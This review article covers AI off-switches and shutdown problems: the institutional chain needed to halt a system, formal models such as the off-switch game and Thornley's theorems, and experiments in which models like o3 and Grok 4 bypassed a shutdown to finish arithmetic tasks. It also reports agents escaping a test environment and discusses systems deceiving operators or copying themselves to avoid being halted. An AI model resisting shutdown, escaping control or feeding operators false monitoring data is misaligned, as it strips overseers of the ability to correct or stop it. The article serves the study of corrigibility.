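# Reliability of Shutdown Mechanisms for Advanced AI Systems Under Pressure

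## What an off-switch is and what can put it under pressure

An off-switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any technical means of halting the system on command. Laws and news reports often call it a kill switch. In arguments about the dangers of AI, it mostly comes up in the reply that people can always switch off a system that proves dangerous. The computer scientist Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, thought this was perhaps the most common answer AI researchers give. Alan Turing had already imagined humans "turning off the power at strategic moments", without putting much faith in the idea. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that officials at the British Foreign Office asked the question in its title during a visit to talk about AI. President Trump made a similar claim,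 saying that people "always have something to stop them", according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026).

Unplugging an AI system is often enough to stop it. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that a local cut-off is probably trivial in technical terms: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks doing the same on a global scale is almost impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) spells out the assumptions that separate the easy case from the hard one: someone must identify the dangerous activity in time, it must sit in components within reach, and interrupting it must not create a greater hazard. These assumptions all hold for a chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers and that nobody relies on much. They may all fail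 for a system that does harm gradually, across several organisations, inside a service people cannot do without.

### What there is to halt

A model is the trained network that produces outputs. A system is the model together with the programs, accounts, tools and servers it acts through. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human supervision. An operator is the person or organisation that runs a system and can halt at least part of it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, separates model, system and agent in much the same way.

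The difference between model and system matters in practice. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only outputs a request, and a surrounding program, which holds the account, carries it out. Likewise, if a model writes a plan to avoid shutdown, the plan takes effect only if the program acts on it. The program is ordinary software, which an operator can halt by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection.

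Halts also vary in scope. The smallest ends one conversation or task while the model keeps serving other users. Scribner reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. A larger halt ends a deployment, meaning the model's use in a particular product or by a particular customer. The model's weights, the file of learned numbers that defines it, stay in storage and may be running elsewhere. Halting a training run, the long computation that produces a model, prevents a new model from being finished but doesn't affect models already in use.

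Halting every copy of a model is the hardest kind of shutdown, because weights can be copied like any other file. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a given system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Once a developer has published the weights, no operator can recall every copy.

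Some people use the word more broadly. In Canadian parliamentary proceedings published on openparliament.ca, one speaker uses "off-switch" to mean the technical, institutional and legal capacity to restrict frontier AI development in general. A country could have that capacity and still be unable to halt a particular agent, or the reverse.

Whether an AI system can be switched off depends on what has to be stopped, and a broader halt does more collateral damage. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that cutting power to one chip and cutting power to a data centre are both off-switches. Blocking one account may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures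 at once, each controlled by a different company.

### The links of a successful stop

Perez argues that a switch is a device, whereas stopping is something institutions do. A stop, in this sense, is the whole act of halting a system, and it succeeds completely only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone decides that it warrants a halt.
3. That person has stop authority, the recognised right to order one.
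4. Someone with technical access carries out the order.
5. The halt reaches everything that is running.
6. The system stays off.
7. Whatever depended on the system survives without it.

Write L₁ to L₇ for these links. The chance that the stop succeeds is the chance that they all hold together:

P(stop) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(L₇ given L₁ to L₆)

This product cannot exceed the probability of the least likely link. If each link holds 95 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the stop works about 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If six links are certain and the seventh holds one time in five, the stop works one time in five, and further work on the other six cannot improve that. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to a demonstration that the switch itself works. It tests only the fourth link, so it is weak evidence that the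 whole chain will hold.

People can see a warning sign without understanding what it means. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents under test in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Automatic limits can shorten this delay because they act on a warning sign before anybody understands the cause, but someone still has to decide in advance where to set them.

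People may not press a working stop button even when the danger is obvious. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. A transit employee finally pressed it. The man died ten days later.

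With AI, the authority is rarely so clear. The party with the legal right to halt a system may lack the technical means, and the party best placed to see the danger may have neither the right nor the means. Perez also describes the opposite defect, in which an agent obeys a stop command without checking who issued it, so a stranger can shut it down. The organisation able to carry out an order need not be the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues write that anyone issuing such an order would first have to find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked.

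An off-switch has to reach processes as well as machines. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that halting one component ends the wider activity only if the remaining components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too, and that a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other programs have already received. The system must also stay off. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

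The last link is reaching a safe state, in which the halted system and whatever depended on it do no further harm. Stopping a system does not guarantee this. In a chemical plant, for example, an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process was keeping under control. For an AI system that allocates electricity or schedules hospital staff, a safe state requires people, procedures or other systems that can take over the work. A stop that fails at this link or the fifth is not the complete rescue implied by the common reply, but it may still be worth having because it can prevent further damage, even though earlier damage remains.

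### Resistance by the system, pressure on the operators

Links can fail through bad luck or poor design. They can also fail under pressure during a shutdown, and that pressure may come from the system or from the circumstances of the people in charge.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by a system that prevents, delays or evades its own halting. Older machines offer little precedent for this. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model its shutdown mechanism and act to defeat it. The agent need not be hostile or fear death to do so. Russell argues that a machine pursues whatever objective people gave it, and that it will fail at almost any objective if it is off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has maintained that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that no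 instinct is needed, because staying on follows as a subgoal from the task.

That reply seems right about a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed objective. How closely real systems resemble such a machine is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that continued operation can be useful to a system, but deny that every capable AI must therefore resist intervention. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge.

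Operators can face pressure not to shut a system down even when it is behaving normally. Much of this pressure is commercial. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," Vermeer told Hall, even where a local switch is trivial to build. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, also stresses how hard it is to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. Rivalry adds to the pressure. A company that pauses while its competitors continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, and governments reason about rival countries in the same way. An armed force that relied on a system might have to halt it in the middle of an operation. If millions of people use a service every day, the public can also press operators to keep it running.

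Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to shut a system down, potentially before they had all the information. Waiting for proof may take too long, but an operator who acts without it will sometimes halt a harmless service and have to answer for it. The fear of a false alarm is reasonable, since even an escalator's emergency stop can injure riders when someone presses it needlessly. One remedy is to make halting the default. Under procedures that Scribner describes, OpenAI's responders must pause an activity flagged by the company's monitor unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

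The two pressures call for different remedies. Even a perfectly corrigible system will keep running if its operator won't order a shutdown, and a resolute operator still can't stop copies that are out of reach. The pressures can also combine. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could make the people who would order a shutdown hesitate by deceiving or coercing them, or could keep them from noticing a problem by feeding them false monitoring data. The system would then be deliberately causing several links to fail together, and an estimate that treated those failures as independent would be far too optimistic.

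How to shut down AI systems, until then largely a specialists' question, became a public one in 2026. In June a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two of its most capable models from all users. Weeks later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers then called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development, as Perez relates. Members of Congress also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. By September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was raising the idea of mandatory kill switches, while the British government rejected calls for one, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). Six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that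 AI would someday destroy humanity, according to polling that Klaassen and Frazier cite in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). The same article warns that it remains unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

### Irremovable systems and preventive constraints

An off-switch can pass every technical test and still go unused because shutting the system down would do too much harm. A system is irremovable when those entitled to remove it cannot do so, or cannot do so without consequences they find unacceptable. A familiar example is a bank that is "too big to fail". A government may have the legal power to close it and still keep it open, because savers, borrowers and other banks would suffer. *Can't we just unplug it?* draws the parallel with AI and adds that whoever would lose from a system's removal has a reason to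 fight it, so it is unclear who the "we" in the title is. The essay predicts that this kind of dependence, including emotional attachment to AI companions, will make systems hard to unplug sooner than any defences of their own will.

Removability, by contrast, means having practical alternatives to the system. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep the ability to correct their use of AI, mentions moving to another provider, returning to a lower-technology process, and ending an application while the underlying service continues. These alternatives tend to disappear while everything is going well. Staff forget the old procedure or the other supplier closes, and the system can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

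A preventive constraint is an institutional rule, in force before any emergency, that keeps a system removable. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose one for agents, which often keep running after the person who set them up has moved on. Each agent would get an expiry date and stop on that date unless someone renewed it. This shifts the need to act from whoever wants to stop the agent to whoever wants to keep it running. Renewal can become a formality, however, and some technical mechanism still has to stop expired agents, so a preventive constraint of this kind depends on an off-switch.

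The two nevertheless impose their burdens at different times. Relying on an off-switch means letting a system spread and become important, then counting on people to halt it in a crisis despite whatever resistance and pressure exist by then. A preventive constraint imposes a smaller burden earlier, but one that is harder to justify because there is less evidence of danger. How far each can be relied on depends on whether systems resist shutdown, where a halt can take effect, and what operators do when a stop is due. It depends just as much on whether institutions follow their own rules once those rules become burdensome.

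## What formal models say about whether an AI system will accept shutdown

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown began as an argument about goals, years before there was a system to test it on. Stephen Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Russell argued that staying on is a subgoal of almost any task, and his version is best known for a line about a machine sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the passage behind that line, which extends the point to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

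A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Suppose an agent expects to achieve its goal to degree V(on) if it stays on and V(off) if it does not. Some act of interference would cut the chance of shutdown from g to f, at a cost c. An agent that maximises expected achievement will interfere whenever

(g − f) × (V(on) − V(off)) > c

Suppose an agent sent to fetch coffee values getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0, and has a one in ten chance of being shut down first. The agent does better by disabling the switch as long as the effort of doing so lowers the value of the outcome by less than 0.1. It will act on this only if it knows about the switch, can affect it, and chooses by weighing outcomes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example that fails the first two requirements. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what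 people want. If a system understands its situation, the outcome also depends on what the system "wants", which Thornley uses as shorthand for acting as if it had a goal.

Most proposed remedies change one of the terms in this inequality, for instance by making shutdown as attractive to the agent as staying on. The best-known remedy makes the value of staying on depend on the operator's decision.

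### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a human and a machine that pursues what the human values but is unsure what that is. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once and bypass oversight, for example by disabling the off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and waiting for the human to permit it or switch the machine off.

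A perfectly rational human permits the action only if U is positive. Deferring is then worth the average of max(U, 0), while acting is worth the average of U. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof mirrors a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the human's decision is the information, because pressing the switch is evidence that the action was a bad idea. If the switch went off at random, it would provide no evidence about the action, and the machine would have no reason to wait.

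Real operators make mistakes. Say the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong call with probability e in either case. The three options are worth:

- Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e
- Switching off: 0

Deferring beats acting only if e is below 1 − p. (It must also beat switching off, which requires e to be below p.)

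| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops beating acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.98 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2% |

A machine that is 60 per cent sure its action is right should defer even to a rather poor judge. If it is 98 per cent sure and the operator is wrong one time in twenty, it does better to act, which is worth 9.6, than to defer, which is worth 9.3. The machine's confidence and the operator's errors both weaken the incentive to defer, and both may well occur in an emergency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine certain of the human's values will defer only to a human who never errs. They do not think this is always a fault, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

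The example assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely, but pressure on operators usually makes one more likely than the other. Let a be the chance that the human blocks a good action and b the chance that the human permits a bad one. Deferring then beats acting when (1 − p)(1 − b) > p × a. Operators who are reluctant to halt a profitable system have a high b and an a close to zero, so the condition still holds, but narrowly. In this model, the system gains almost nothing by deferring to them, but it also has no reason to resist shutdown, because they will hardly ever order it, even when they should. It has a reason to bypass the switch when operators are likely to halt good actions, in a panic or on a false alarm.

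In the original paper the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the chance that the human permits an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track what is really at stake. The second is what the machine expects to lose if the overruling is just noise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and this pattern of error as typically unrealistic, and reduces the machine's choice under arbitrary beliefs to five statistics.

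A designer might try to strengthen the machine's incentive to accept shutdown by making it less sure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Ignoring uncertainty about a person's values is worse for oversight, though. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ran 1,000 simulated games in which the machine learned those values from 30 noisy choices. Deferring to the person was never optimal for a machine that kept only its single best estimate, whereas machines that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, did defer. The same paper criticises a common way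 of training language models, in which people must say which of two answers they prefer. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The machine treats this inconsistency as human error, which weakens the case for deferring.

### When the two sides know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and find that a machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

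In their example, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

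If the assistant always asks first, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives them an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, their average payoff rises to 7/4, because the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

A machine can always defer to the human if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and it never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information that it lacks. For cases in between, Garber and colleagues construct games in which, counterintuitively, giving the human more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often. They also show that allowing the machine one additional possible message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring, though a machine able to report everything it has observed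 can again always defer.

The game treats every way of avoiding oversight as the same move, so an assistant that deletes files without asking counts the same as one that sabotages its off-switch, though most people would object far more to the sabotage. Garber and colleagues show that the best joint policy sometimes leaves the human out of the decision, but they do not model a system that disobeys an order it has already received.

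Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) questions the assumptions behind the game. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and expect to revise their beliefs by the standard rules of probability. An agent built differently might not value learning at all, and an agent that does value it might still doubt that watching people will reveal what they really prefer. Benavoli and colleagues answer several such objections, for example by showing that rough updating still works better than none. They concede, as an open issue, that a system might not update in the required way when it receives people's preferences. In the worked example, such a system would treat the operator's decision as carrying little information, however good the operator was.

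### Thornley's three theorems

In the off-switch game, the designer has already built a machine that aims at human values. Thornley assumes much less. In Thornley's version, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once.

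The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. It has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
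3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
4. Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. It thinks at least one step ahead.
6. It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Any such agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers to shut down.

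The agent would be safe, then, if it had no preference about whether the button gets pressed, but the second theorem shows how rarely that can happen. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it likes better than X it also likes better than Y. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, up to five, whether its run is short or long. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so in at least thirty it prefers that the button be pressed or that it not be. An agent that distinguished between fewer outcomes would have such a preference less often, but it would also be worse at its job.

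The third theorem shows when an agent will tamper with the shutdown button even if it must give something up to do so. It again assumes completeness and the first two conditions, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown comes. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient, meaning that it is willing to accept less now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Thornley shows that, if an additional step with no discoveries is worth nothing to the agent, it will also give up those 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from making the 101 discoveries. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to control the button. Much of an agent's usefulness also depends on its patience, so a designer who makes it less patient makes it less useful.

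Thornley doubts that the most obvious solution, training the agent to dislike tampering so that the sixth condition no longer holds, can give real assurance. Designers can penalise each form of tampering they think of during training, but an agent could also mislead people, bargain with them, enlist other agents or build a decoy button. Nobody can yet tell whether an agent has learned a general aversion to tampering or only aversions to specific forms of it. Even a general aversion might fail once the agent met an opportunity far larger than any in training.

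### Designs for accepting shutdown, and where they break

One early design, utility indifference, comes from Stuart Armstrong and from Nate Soares and colleagues, whose *Corrigibility* (2015) introduced the shutdown problem. The designer adds a correcting term to the agent's goal so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. If the agent expects 8 units of utility from staying on and none from shutting down, it gets a bonus of 8 for shutting down. The two options then have equal value, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the button, but it also has no reason to protect it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reading, the best Soares and colleagues could get was an agent indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. Indifference is also fragile, because any small improvement to one of two equally ranked options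 makes the agent prefer that option. For example, the agent would disable the switch if doing so saved it a second of work.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong address a different danger in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A system that learns by trial and error may learn from being interrupted. For example, a warehouse robot that people keep stopping near a doorway might learn to avoid the doorway, or the people. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of behaviour imposed from outside. They prove that, with limits on how often interruptions happen, learning methods that can learn about the best behaviour while following another end up with the same policy as if nobody had interfered. Interruptions therefore don't teach these systems avoidance. The result does not help with an agent that already understands its off-switch and can work out, without any past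 interruption, that shutdown would prevent it from completing its task.

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the agent has preferences only between trajectories (courses of events) of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer discovering five facts to four in a long run, but it would have no preference between a long run and a short one. Adding a fact to the long run would not create a preference, although it would if the agent were merely indifferent, so small gains cannot lead the agent to tamper.

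Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind in gridworlds, simple board games in which the agent collects coins and can press a button that changes the length of the game. The agents learned to vary the length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time resulted. Thorstad objects that there is no upper limit on how many coins such an agent can miss. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, an ordinary agent presses it whenever more time means more coins. The trained agent presses it about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

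The arithmetic is right, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. But some of what is lost is effort spent on prolonging the run, which the design is supposed to remove. The objection is most serious for jobs that require the agent to keep itself going, such as by recharging its battery before a delivery. For other jobs, an operator who wants a longer run can arrange one.

Benavoli and colleagues would instead give the stop command absolute priority through a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares options on whether they comply with the command and considers task value only to break ties, so no amount of task value can make disobedience the better option. A finite bonus for obedience would not guarantee this. If a task is worth at most 10 and obedience is worth 15, the agent obeys, but with two such tasks it could gain 20 by ignoring the command. The bonus would have to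 grow without limit as the number of tasks grew. An infinite bonus would leave the agent unable to tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

This solves the problem within the model, which assumes that the shutdown command comes from outside and that the agent cannot influence whether it comes. A system that hid its mistakes so that nobody thought to stop it would break no rule, because no command would have arrived. Benavoli and colleagues leave behaviour over time to later work, including Thornley's case of an agent that gives something up now to control the button later. They also leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system. They note that learning it from people's choices is unreliable, because if the data does not record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the system learns whichever preference was more common. They also rely on the surroundings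 to make an abrupt halt safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over after an autopilot switches off.

One unusual design makes shutdown the system's main goal. Conitzer, who developed the idea from proposals by Goldstein and Robinson and others, compares it to a safety valve. The system sits inside two nested sandboxes, closed environments that limit what it can reach, with a simple button between them that shuts it down. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any system capable enough to be worrying could break out and press the button. A system too weak to get out pursues its second goal of being helpful. Because the system prefers being shut down, V(off) is larger than V(on), and the reasoning in the coffee argument leads it to seek shutdown rather than avoid it.

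Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might choose a destructive way to get itself shut down, or first create other systems to make sure it stays off. It might also be able to manipulate people through its ordinary interface but not leave the inner sandbox, which would mean the designers had made that sandbox too strong.

Other failures involve the operators. If the system shuts itself down during valuable work, its owners may restart it with the button harder to reach, and repeat this until the shutdown mechanism no longer works. Or the system may run for years before finding the button, by which time people depend on it for their survival. Conitzer thinks designs that leave the decision to people face the same pressures, since people may misjudge the system or keep it running for its benefits. Perez finds that engineering work on shutdown resistance has made real progress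 but has not produced a robust solution.

### Thorstad's case against catastrophic resistance

Thorstad asks whether any of this work supports the arguments about human extinction that rely on it. Those arguments depend on the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and does not try to prevent the request, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). Thorstad examines the main arguments for this claim and finds a missing premise in each.

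Thorstad objects that the argument from self-preservation is framed around one goal at a time, when agents may have many goals and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, can count against staying on. This is correct, because V(on) has to include everything the agent values, so an agent that minded defying people would gain less from resisting. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would ruin most goals an agent might have, but this would discourage resistance only if the agent foresaw the catastrophe. In the off-switch game, an agent with good intentions could resist because it is confident that its plan is sound and that the operator is mistaken.

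Thorstad argues against Thornley's first theorem with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent that would rather stay on may prefer to shut down when asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also see defying them as bad in itself. Thornley had argued that nobody knows how to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that dogs do not always obey either, but they do not eat their owners.

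People who use Thornley's theorem do overlook the difference between an agent's preferences before and after a request, but each half of Thorstad's reply depends on a condition. How far a request changes the agent's estimate depends on the agent's confidence and the operator's record, so the 2 per cent threshold from the worked example applies here too. And training has to produce respect for people's wishes. Thorstad's statement of the problem also includes agents that try to prevent the request from being made. Such an agent acts before it receives a request, so its behaviour depends on its preferences at that point, which are the ones Thornley's theorem describes.

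Other theorems compare how many reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour, favour shutdown and how many favour avoiding it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, showed that in certain environments most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, roughly because an agent that stays on can reach many outcomes and one that shuts down can reach only one. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied the idea to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, another can be made by swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state to which the agent could keep returning. The new function fits the training equally well and, if the agent is patient enough, favours staying on. The more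 such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

Thorstad's strongest objection is to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal does not become likely to steal an albino snake just because the situation is new and offers many ways to misbehave. Trained systems also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues, that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Counting possible reward functions is therefore poor evidence that a system will resist shutdown. But generalisation is not evidence that it will comply either, because a system rewarded in training for finishing tasks despite obstacles might treat a shutdown as one more obstacle.

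Thorstad also considers the experiments too narrow to support the catastrophic claim, since the leading study involved no serious harm and clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. The critique shows that the theorems alone do not make catastrophic resistance likely. But an operator who relies on an off-switch needs a reason to think the system will comply, and gaps in the argument for resistance do not provide one. Resistance well short of catastrophe could also make a shutdown fail.

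### From idealised agents to trained models

A proof about an idealised agent applies to any system that meets its conditions, but nobody can yet establish whether a trained model meets them. No designer wrote down the model's preferences, and it may not have stable ones. Its network contains no labelled value for p, the probability that its plan is good, or e, the probability that its operator is wrong. The model may also behave differently in response to two wordings of the same request, which an agent with fixed preferences over outcomes would not do.

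The theorems still limit how confident a developer can reasonably be that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone. Thornley points out that this confidence should not exceed the developer's confidence that the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. A developer who is 80 per cent sure of a violation can be at most 80 per cent sure that the agent will leave the button alone in the situations the theorems cover. A violation does not guarantee this behaviour, since a model with inconsistent preferences violates transitivity but may still resist shutdown on some occasions.

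Guarantees of acceptance have the same weakness. An instruction to give the stop command absolute priority, even one worded as a lexicographic ranking, does not by itself give a model that ranking. Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one influence on a language model's output, and that earlier training to complete every objective could lead a system to delay even a shutdown it had been instructed to seek. The proof by Benavoli and colleagues would apply to a model only if training had produced the ranking, and the main evidence for that at present is the model's behaviour.

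However, experimenters can test what the formal models imply. If the off-switch game describes real systems, those systems should defer less as they become more confident and as the operator's record gets worse, and they should be more likely to obey a shutdown order that comes with a good reason than one that looks arbitrary. If Thornley's third theorem describes them, systems that plan further ahead should go to greater lengths to control the switch. The rate of resistance (the share of trials in which a system interferes with shutdown) is more informative when the experiment varies these factors one at a time.

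All the arguments for resistance also depend on the agent being able to affect its own off-switch. In the inequality for the coffee machine, an agent that cannot change the probability of shutdown has nothing to gain by trying, whatever its goals. A mechanism beyond its reach, such as hardware that stops unless someone renews its permission to run, would make the agent's preferences matter much less without changing them.

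## Experiments on whether current models resist shutdown

Researchers test whether a model will accept shutdown by giving it a task, letting it discover that someone is about to shut it down, and counting how often it interferes. Reported rates range from zero to nearly 100 per cent, sometimes for the same model given slightly different instructions, so a rate means little without the test conditions.

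### Arithmetic with a shutdown notice

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models (LLMs). Each model used a computer's command line to work through a short list of simple mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the model's next request would shut down the machine, which would prevent it from finishing the list. A run counted as resistance if the model bypassed the shutdown and went on to later problems.

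The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction about how to treat it. Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. These figures describe the models' default behaviour, which can hardly be called disobedience.

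The runs in which the user told the model to allow the shutdown are harder to explain away. That instruction brought GPT-5 down to 0 per cent and o3 to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 needed a much stronger one:

| What the user told Grok 4 | Share of runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | between 88% and 95% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
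| Allow it, with priority over every other instruction | 2% |

When prompts explicitly told models not to interfere with shutdown, the highest interference rate for any model and prompt was 97 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) was 96 to 98 per cent.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. This was unexpected, because the system prompt precedes the user's messages and is supposed to take priority over them. There is no settled explanation. The result is a problem for developers who build products on these models, because the system prompt is where they put standing rules and would naturally put this one.

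Thorstad objects that this is one study of one task, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, a model already thought to pose unusually high safety risks. Most of the other results could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for the runs with a clear instruction, but it reassures only operators who use one of the other models and give that instruction.

A small replication supports the original finding that models sometimes resist shutdown, and that the rate depends on the prompt's wording. In a one-week project for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, a participant reran the published code on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs in the original experiment, a difference that is borderline statistically significant. When the prompts made it unmistakable that shutdown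 took priority, the model resisted in none of another 100 runs. A model that resisted 3 per cent of the time would still show no resistance in about one in twenty sets of 100 runs.

Rates that low still matter when an operator has many agents to halt. If each of 100 agents has an independent 2 per cent chance of resisting, the chance that all comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Copies of one model that have read the same instructions probably do not behave independently, so resistance might instead be clustered, with little or none in most shutdowns and many agents resisting at once in a few.

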